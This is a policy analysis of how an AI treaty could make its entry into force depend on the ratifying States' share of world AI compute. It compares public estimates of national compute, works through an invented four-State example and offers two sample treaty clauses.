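Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner, presumably of the chips, since DayOne owns the buildings. A clause that referred to the "owner" of a data centre would not settle which of the two it meant. If the depositary credited the chips to Indonesia by location and to the United States by ownership, it would count them twice in the numerator. Each treaty therefore needs a single attribution rule for all States.

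Batam has about 0.4 per cent of the 20 million H100e that ChinaTalk takes as the world total, so the rule would matter there only in a close count. It matters much more for China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have bought about 460,000 H100e of foreign chips legally and about 904,000 H100e of Chinese chips, which together make up 7 per cent of the world total. Including about 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips would raise the share to 9 per cent. Chinese firms also rent about a million H100e abroad, which would bring it to 14 per cent. The largest uncertainty in the rental figure is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

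The rule matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute these companies use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, but the main partners are also American.

A data centre's location is the nearest equivalent of a ship's flag. A State can inspect a building on its territory, and nobody can move a data centre to another country in days. The International Court of Justice preferred registered tonnage in 1960 partly for its certainty, which is also a reason to use location. But a host government may have little say over what its foreign tenants do. If the treaty's main duties fell on the companies that own or use the chips, their home States might be better placed to enforce it.

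Ownership and use are also harder to establish. Epoch AI attributes ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", because some sites belong jointly to a technology company, a developer and outside investors. It does not know who owns the chips at one of Asia's largest sites, in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, which its *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts at 584,000 H100e. Users can change with a contract. SpaceXAI owns the data centre Colossus 1, but Epoch AI names Anthropic, a competitor, as its user. Cloud companies rarely disclose such details. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer.

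### What the public figures show

Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, lists of supercomputers and other public sources, and found 501 AI systems that had started operating since the beginning of 2019. They included a system only if it was at least 1 per cent as fast as the leading system at the time. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total speed in 16-bit operations, and China had about 15 per cent.

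The data behind these shares cover only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues think their national shares are reliable because they cross-checked them against other data, but they warn that adding a single system can change the distribution. Suppose their data covered 15 per cent of the world's capacity and the American share of the rest was 60 per cent. The true American share would then be about 62 per cent instead of 75, a large enough difference to change whether many thresholds are met.

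Other researchers have reused these figures because they have nothing better. In a paper on the building boom of 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, still relied on a May 2025 figure that put almost three-quarters of the total in the United States.

Epoch AI's newer data on data centres cover more. Epoch AI estimates that the sites in its database had 46 per cent of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79. But the list does not directly give national shares, because it includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States to balance its coverage. A country with many sites too small for the list would also appear to have less compute than it does.

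Epoch AI expects its power estimates for individual sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so a site listed at 100 megawatts probably has between 71 and 140. In the total for a State with many sites, independent errors would partly cancel out. Errors from a wrong assumption about which chips a company had installed would not, because the assumption would affect all of that company's sites.

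Epoch AI has a separate dataset on ownership, which starts from chipmakers' sales. According to this dataset, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The dataset does not show which country the chips are in. Its "China" category covers companies based in mainland China and leaves out smuggled chips unless the reader switches on a separate estimate.

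| Source | Date | Basis | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | Location, 16-bit speed | 75 | 15 | about 5 (EU) |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Ownership, H100e | at least 71 | | |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | H100e | | 5 | |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | Power | | 11.5 | about 5 |
| ChinaTalk | 2026 | Use, including rented and smuggled chips, H100e | | 14 | |

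ChinaTalk gives a 90 per cent range for China of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, or 9 to 24 per cent of its world total. The five estimates use different units, dates and rules, so they don't contradict one another, and a depositary could not average them.

Official figures are hard to compare with any of these. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a Chinese government plan to reach 300 exaflops in 32-bit operations in 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that put China's AI compute at the end of 2025 at 1,590 exaflops, without giving the number format. That equals about 1.6 million H100e if the figure is for 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for the chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if it is for 8-bit operations. Even a truthful government declaration would be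 ambiguous unless the treaty prescribed the format.

### Could any of these data sets serve as the register?

The commercial ship database works for treaties because it starts from national ship registers. Nobody keeps such registers for AI chips, so Epoch AI has to infer most of what a registrar would know.

Epoch AI decided that a building at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had started operating partly because satellite images showed coloured streaks on the cooling fans, a sign that they were turning. It also had to estimate how many of the racks there were in use, according to its *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its staff first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size. They corrected the mistake, but a depositary might have used the figure before then.

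Epoch AI has some advantages over the compiler of the shipping data. Its data are free, and it publishes its formulas, many of its sources and its error margins, so a small government could check an entry without buying access. It is an independent nonprofit founded in 2021. Grants from Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder, paid for much of its early work, and it also offers paid research and advice. Its staff vet every entry, but no government confirms the figures, whereas IMO members confirm the tonnage used to set their dues. A government that disagrees with a figure also has no right to an answer.

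Errors can also arise when others reuse data. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, draws on the data set that Pilz and colleagues began and gives the United States 39.7 million H100e. That is almost fifty times Pilz and colleagues' total for working American systems, and more than twice the world stock of just over 15 million in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The ranking probably includes planned sites.

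None of these sources could now do what the ship database does. Epoch AI comes closest, and its estimates would be most useful for checking the figures governments declare. They could show, for instance, that a State with three large data centres had declared only one.

The world total might be easier to establish than the national shares, since a few designers, chiefly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, supply most of the chips. Their sales give an imperfect estimate of the total. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not be put to use until months later, in another country. Cumulative sales also include chips that have since failed.

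### A total that grows while the staff check it

The IMO took until early 2016 to verify tonnage for deposits made in November 2015, and the world fleet hardly changed during that time. Compute grows much faster. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the world total grew at that rate, it would rise by 26 per cent during a three-month check.

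The total stock of AI compute, however, has grown faster than the leading systems. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled worldwide in 2025, measured in H100e, which is 32 per cent every three months. Measured in power, the stock grows more slowly because newer chips do more with each watt. Europe 2031 puts that growth at about 2.2 times a year, or 22 per cent every three months, and forecasts that it will slow further.

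If compute grows at the same rate everywhere, no State's share changes. Errors arise when the depositary combines figures from different dates. If the ratifying States held exactly 55 per cent on the day of the last deposit, and the depositary divided their compute on that day by a world total from three months later, the result would be 42 per cent. The same mistake with tonnage would usually change the result by a fraction of a percentage point.

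Shares also change when countries' compute grows at different rates. If the ratifying States' compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and everyone else's by a factor of 3, a share of 55.0 per cent on the day of deposit would fall to 53.9 per cent after three months.

Growth is also uneven. In Globaia's copy of the data, the combined speed of all listed sites rose by half between March and June 2026 and by a sixth between June and September. One opening can shift a national share. Epoch AI's database adds about 300,000 H100e to the Nusajaya site in Malaysia on 2 October 2026, the date it gives for four more buildings starting work. The sites in the database had about 13.9 million H100e at the start of September. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says they covered 44 per cent of the world's compute that month, so the world total was roughly 32 million. The four buildings would be almost 1 per cent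 of that, more than the 0.65 percentage points by which the ballast water convention missed its threshold. Epoch AI's staff estimated the October date from spring images that showed the buildings nearly complete, allowing six months for construction to finish and the chips to reach full capacity.

The world total is even less certain than the date. If the September coverage estimate had the same range as the December one, the 32 million could be anything from 18 to 46 million.

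The usual methods for choosing a reference date work badly when the resource grows as fast as compute. The IMO's year-end figures can be eleven months old when a State joins. If compute tripled over the year, a State that had kept pace with the world would by then have about 2.7 times as much as the figure used for it. A fixed table would become even more outdated, and far sooner than Kyoto's did. After two years of tripling, its total would be one-ninth of the actual stock of chips, and a State that had built nothing would still have its original weight.

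### What carries over from emissions and shipping

A compute-weighted trigger would raise several problems familiar from existing resource-weighted thresholds. The ratifying states' compute and the world total would have to be measured under the same definition. A private data provider could stop publishing or change its method when the count was close to the threshold. Governments could also overstate their holdings unless declaring more compute raised their dues or duties.

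A more basic difference is that chips have no public register. Each chip has a serial number, but no authority lists which country it is in, and companies treat the size and use of their clusters as commercial secrets.

Compute also has far fewer large holders. Five US companies hold 71 per cent of it, so if the depositary counted by owner, the United States could block any treaty with a threshold above 29 per cent. Its ratification alone would also meet any resource threshold up to 71 per cent, so other states would have to join only if the treaty also set a minimum number of ratifications. Under Kyoto's table, the United States could neither block entry into force nor meet the emissions threshold alone. But having so few holders makes the figures easier to collect. The compiler of shipping figures has to track more than 100,000 vessels, whereas five companies' records would cover most of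 the world's AI compute, if the US government required the companies to disclose them.

Military chips would need their own rule. Shipping conventions can exempt warships by type, but an army and a company can use the same chips, sometimes in the same rented building. Secret stocks could distort both the numerator and the denominator. ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips in China alone ranges from 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e. Other governments could check a declaration against satellite images, building and power permits, chipmakers' delivery records and, where the law required cloud companies to keep them, records of who rents the chips.

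## How could a compute-weighted clause be written so that it can be certified?

No published draft of an AI treaty appears to contain a compute-weighted trigger. Drafts since 2023 use compute to decide which AI systems and data centres the rules cover. Their entry-into-force rules, where they have them, simply count states.

### What the AI treaty drafts provide

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a complete treaty that would ban AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to develop. It would enter into force 60 days after the second instrument of ratification was deposited with the UN Secretary-General. Any two States could therefore bring it into force, even two that were unlikely to break the ban, such as Iceland and Fiji. The entry-into-force article also has a drafting slip, because it counts only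 ratifications although States may also join by acceptance, approval or accession. On a literal reading, a State that acceded would not count towards the two.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and allow clusters of more than 16 H100 equivalents only in monitored facilities. Its closing articles cover revision, withdrawal and duration but set no condition for entry into force, although one schedules a review conference for three years after the agreement enters into force.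 The closing articles of a companion draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, set no condition either.

Both drafts recognise the large AI powers through council seats. The United States and China are the first members of the council that would govern the MIRI agreement, and amendments need the council's consensus. The companion draft reserves five of fifteen council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, on the reasoning that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have floundered without them. The same reasoning would support requiring certain States to ratify before the treaty enters into force.

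A review of treaty proposals since 2023, announced in the forum post *New AI safety treaty paper out*, focuses on risk thresholds, regulations, types of agreement and processes such as auditing and verification, but not on entry into force. It ends with its own proposal, which includes a compute threshold above which developers would face "rigorous oversight".

The AI treaty that has got furthest is the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 States, opened for signature in 2024. It enters into force after five signatories, including at least three of the Council's members, consent to be bound, regardless of their compute. OhmyNews' *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절*, a South Korean report of September 2026, notes that the European Union ratified in May, that the United States has signed but not ratified, and that China is not among the States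 that may join.

### The case against weighting

In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports his view that any durable approach must give all States a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models or the most money. A compute-weighted trigger is hard to reconcile with that view, because most States would add almost nothing to the required share of compute.

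A compute-weighted threshold could also stop willing governments from bringing a treaty into force. Five days before the speech, 20 countries and the European Union had endorsed a call for international oversight of AI, which the United States, China and India did not sign, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. Those 20 countries could meet a threshold based on the number of ratifications as soon as their parliaments agreed, but they could not reach 60 per cent of world compute, because the United States has well over half of it.

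Under a live count, weighting also rewards a government for building data centres, even if the treaty exists to restrain their construction, because each one it opens increases its influence over the treaty. This effect is probably small, since nobody builds a data centre for the sake of a treaty clause, but a government that is building anyway still strengthens its veto.

The most serious objection to a compute-weighted clause is that the threshold would have to be very high to make China's ratification necessary. Scher and colleagues think an agreement needs both the United States and China, because a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Estimates of China's share of compute range from about 5 to 14 per cent, so the threshold would have to be above 86 per cent on the highest estimate and above 95 per cent on the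 lowest. At 95 per cent, any other State or group with a little over 5 per cent could also block the treaty. The clause could instead name the two countries, which takes one line and needs no statistics.

A long list of named States can keep a treaty from entering into force, though. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, must be ratified by 44 named States, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. At the end of 2023, nine of those ratifications were still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed without ratifying, India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed ratification only by its three depositary governments (Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States) and 40 other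 States, and it entered into force within two years.

A list of named States also fixes a judgement about which States matter when the treaty is drafted. A weighted clause can count a State that nobody expected to become important, and it allows one large holder of compute to substitute for another. It is therefore worth the added difficulty if no single State is indispensable and the ranking of holders may change. If a treaty's whole purpose is to make two rivals stop together, naming them is the better method.

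### The same ratifications, counted two ways

Suppose negotiators still choose weighting, with a threshold of 60 per cent. In this invented case, four large holders, A to D, and everybody else hold the world's compute, which is scaled to total 100 units at adoption.

| State | Share at adoption | Yearly growth factor | Stock after two years | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2.2 | 242 | 42.5 |
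| B | 15 | 3 | 135 | 23.7 |
| C | 12 | 2 | 48 | 8.4 |
| D | 8 | 2.5 | 50 | 8.8 |
| Others | 15 | 2.5 | 93.75 | 16.5 |

If A and C ratify, they hold 62 per cent on a fixed table and meet the threshold whether they deposit their instruments after a month or after ten years. On a live count they also start at 62 per cent, but both are growing more slowly than the world total, so their share falls below 60 per cent within five months, sooner than most parliaments could ratify a treaty. After two years they have 290 of 568.75 units, or 51.0 per cent.

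D then joins, which brings the total to 340 units, or 59.8 per cent. The treaty is now 1.25 units short of its threshold. That is little more than 1 per cent of what the "others" hold, so one small State could close the gap.

A recount then finds that the compiler overlooked one of A's data centres, and raises A's stock by 2 per cent. The extra 4.84 units are added to both the numerator and the denominator, so the share rises to 344.84 of 573.59, or 60.1 per cent. An increase of 1.3 per cent in A's figure would have been enough to reach 60 per cent. No existing estimate of a country's compute is close to that precise.

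| States that have ratified | Fixed table | Live count after two years | Live count after the recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 62 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| A, C and D | 70 | 59.8 | 60.1 |
| Everyone except A | 50 | 57.5 | 57.0 |

The last row concerns A's veto. If shares are taken from the table, A keeps its veto permanently, because the others' combined share can never exceed 50 per cent. If shares are counted live, A's share falls to 38.2 per cent after three years, and the others could then bring the treaty into force without it.

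B never joins in this example, and neither method requires it to. B is the fastest-growing holder, with almost a quarter of the world's compute after two years, so A's government might well ask why it should bind itself while B continues unrestricted.

### What to count, and for whom

The clause needs a formula for its unit of compute, because the same name can have two definitions. Epoch AI's H100e compares chips by their 8-bit operations. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the same name for 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a "Total Processing Performance" of 15,840 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of each number in bits). A chip that performs 495 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has no 8-bit mode is half an H100 by that definition and a quarter of one by Epoch AI's.

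Suppose the invented shares are in 16-bit operations, and only C's chips lack an 8-bit mode. Counting in 8-bit operations doubles every other State's figure and leaves C's unchanged. A and C then have 59.6 per cent at adoption, and miss the threshold even on the fixed table. Total Processing Performance avoids the problem because a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both.

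Attributing compute to the state where the chips are located is the easiest rule to certify, for much the same reasons that favoured attribution by flag in shipping. It also avoids most overlapping claims, because a chip that is leased or owned by a joint venture is still in only one place. The clause must state whether the European Union's instrument brings in the compute of member states that have not yet ratified, a question the Paris Agreement left open. It should exclude military sites from both the numerator and the denominator, since no depositary could check them.

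Taiwan is a harder case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and the United Nations does not treat it as a separate State. The annotations in If Anyone Builds It suggest copying the arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections. That would deal with inspections but not with how to count Taiwan's data centres. A depositary could include them in the denominator alone, leave them out altogether, or credit them to China if China joined. Crediting them to China would start a dispute that no official should have to settle. Leaving them out is probably cleanest, with a sentence stating that the omission implies nothing about Taiwan's status.

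### Which figures, from which day

The clause should name the source and edition of its figures, and provide for a replacement if the publisher stops or changes its method. The best source for compute would be the treaty's own reporting system, but that does not exist until the treaty is in force. Miotti, for example, has States report the amount and location of their large concentrations of hardware only once they are parties. The hazardous-cargo protocol avoided this problem by requiring every instrument to include figures before it could be accepted, and an AI treaty could do the same.

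Governments could also start exchanging data before any binding agreement. Scher and colleagues sketch a staged path in which the United States and China first exchange yearly confidential disclosures, including the location and capacity of data centres, and other countries then start voluntary disclosures. Governments could use the national totals to fill a table when the treaty is adopted, if they agreed to publish those totals and keep the rest secret.

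The numerator and the denominator must be measured on the same date, and for a live count the choice of date can decide the result. If D joins exactly two years after adoption and the compiler uses figures from three months earlier, A, C and D have 61.2 per cent instead of 59.8. Nobody knows a country's compute on the exact day of a deposit, so the end of the previous quarter is a more practical date, because companies could be made to report for it.

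A rounding rule is easy to write. The clause should require unrounded figures, because the combined 59.8 per cent of A, C and D becomes 60 when rounded to a whole number. Kyoto's Article 25 did not include this requirement.

Missing figures need more thought, because leaving out a country that has not ratified raises the share held by those that have. If a third of the others' compute went unreported and the compiler treated it as zero, A, C and D would have 63.3 per cent, and the treaty would enter into force only because States outside it had not reported. A ratifying State that sends no figure can fairly count as zero. For States outside the treaty, the compiler should use the central estimate from a named independent publication, however rough.

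### Who decides, and by when

A depositary such as the UN Secretary-General will want another body to vouch for the compute figures. The treaty's own agency is the obvious candidate, but it may not exist yet. The agency in the If Anyone Builds It draft, for instance, is created by the treaty itself. Negotiators would have to give the job to an existing body or set up a preparatory commission when they adopt the text. That body would calculate the figures, and the depositary would announce the result.

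Both need a time limit, and the clause should also set out what happens if a limit is missed. If the compiler has not finished after, say, 45 days, the depositary could use the last published figures. Without such a default, a government could cause delay just by answering the compiler's questions slowly.

The clause should say who can challenge a figure. B has signed but not ratified and would like the treaty to fail. It would be unfair to bar B from objecting, since its own figure is in the denominator, but an unlimited right to object would give it a second veto. A workable compromise is to let any signatory challenge a named entry within 30 days if it provides evidence of an error large enough to change the outcome. It must be possible to correct figures upward as well as downward. A gains from a higher figure in the invented case, so the compiler should inspect the overlooked data centre,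 or at least its delivery records and power bills, before adding it.

The remaining question is when the treaty takes effect if a recount succeeds. Suppose it enters into force on the ninetieth day after the last necessary deposit, and D deposits on 1 March. The first count as of that day gives 59.8 per cent, but a recount completed on 10 June gives 60.1 per cent. If the ninety days run from the deposit, the treaty has been in force since 30 May, and companies may have been breaking rules for eleven days while believing that they did not yet apply.

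Backdating entry into force would cause particular trouble with AI. If Anyone Builds It classes any later training of a model created before entry into force as "post-training", so a company that finished a model on 5 June would not know which rules applied to the model. The clause can avoid this by starting the treaty on the ninetieth day after the deposit or the thirtieth day after the announcement, whichever is later. In the example, the treaty would then start on 10 July. A correction in the other direction should count only if it is made before the treaty takes effect.

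### If the share never arrives

An AI treaty could borrow the fallback clause that governments used for a cocoa agreement in 2003. If the treaty has not entered into force by a deadline, the depositary calls a meeting of the States that have joined, and they can bring it into force among themselves. Governments that do not agree stay out.

The fallback does not guarantee an early start. The International Tropical Timber Council's *Extension Of The International Tropical Timber Agreement, 1994* refers to consultations that the UN Secretary-General was to undertake if the 2006 timber agreement was not in force by 1 September 2008. According to the United Nations' *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006*, the agreement entered into force "definitively" under its ordinary rule, Article 39(1), on 7 December 2011. That was more than three years after the 2008 date and almost six years after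 adoption. Timber governments could wait because they had extended the 1994 agreement in the meantime, but an AI treaty would have no predecessor to extend.

The test ban treaty has a much weaker provision. Three years after it opened for signature, the States that had ratified could ask for a conference on how to speed up ratification, but the conference cannot waive the requirement that all 44 listed States ratify.

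In the invented case, a fallback after two years would have made the recount almost irrelevant, because A, C and D could have met and decided to bring the treaty into force with their 59.8 per cent. The drawback is that the threshold would then only delay entry into force. If C had ratified on the understanding that it would not be bound until holders of 60 per cent had joined, it must be free to refuse, so the decision can bind only those who vote for it.

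A cautious group of countries might bring only the treaty's reporting and inspection articles into force at first. These are less of a burden than limits on training, which hurt the first countries to accept them. They would also give the depositary better data for certifying the threshold for the remaining articles, including the current figures needed to keep the compute count up to date.

Large holders can also leave after a treaty enters into force. The United States gave notice on 23 July 2026 that it was leaving the timber agreement, effective 21 October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006*. If A left the invented treaty after two years, C and D would still be bound, with 17 per cent of the world's compute between them. Drafters who want to avoid this can set a minimum share below which the treaty lapses, but someone would then have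 to keep calculating the members' share for as long as the treaty lasted.

### Two sample clauses

A clause based on a fixed table could be short:

1. This Treaty enters into force on the ninetieth day after the date on which at least 20 States, together holding at least 60 per cent of the total capacity in the Annex, have deposited their instruments.
2. The depositary adds the capacities in the Annex and compares the unrounded sum with the total. A State that is not in the Annex has no capacity for this purpose. Later information does not change the Annex.
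3. If this Treaty is not in force three years after its adoption, the States that have deposited instruments may meet and bring all or part of it into force among those of them that agree.

The negotiators settle the unit, attribution, date and treatment of missing figures once, when they draw up the Annex, and after that anyone can do the sum. The minimum of 20 States prevents a single State with a very large share from bringing the treaty into force alone. However, the Annex figures do not reflect later changes. After two years, A and C would meet the required share with 62 per cent when they actually held 51, and B's weight would stay the same even though its compute had tripled. The three-year limit keeps the table from becoming too outdated. Negotiators would also have to agree on every large holder's figure before adoption, when each government has the most to gain from disputing it.

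A live count needs more text:

1. This Treaty enters into force once at least 20 States that have deposited instruments together hold at least 60 per cent of world capacity.
2. Capacity means the combined Total Processing Performance of the AI chips installed in a State's territory, military sites excepted, on the last day of the calendar quarter before the latest deposit. The same date applies to the world total.
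3. Each State sends its figure with its instrument and updates it every quarter. For all other States, the Agency uses the central estimate in the latest edition of [publication].
4. The Agency sends the depositary its unrounded calculation within 45 days of each deposit. If it does not, the depositary uses the last published figures. Any signatory may challenge a named figure within the next 30 days, and the Agency decides within a further 30.
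5. If the result meets paragraph 1, this Treaty enters into force on the ninetieth day after the deposit or the thirtieth day after the depositary announces the result, whichever is later. Later revisions have no effect.

"The Agency" is an existing body or a preparatory commission, and somebody has to fund it before the treaty has any members. The fallback paragraph from the other clause could follow unchanged.

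This design is slower and less predictable than the fixed table. A contested count could take 105 days, and entry into force would take at least 30 more. The quarter-end date is also a compromise, because the figures can be out of date. If D deposited on the last day of a quarter, the Agency would use figures three months old and announce 61.2 per cent, although the true share that day was 59.8 per cent.
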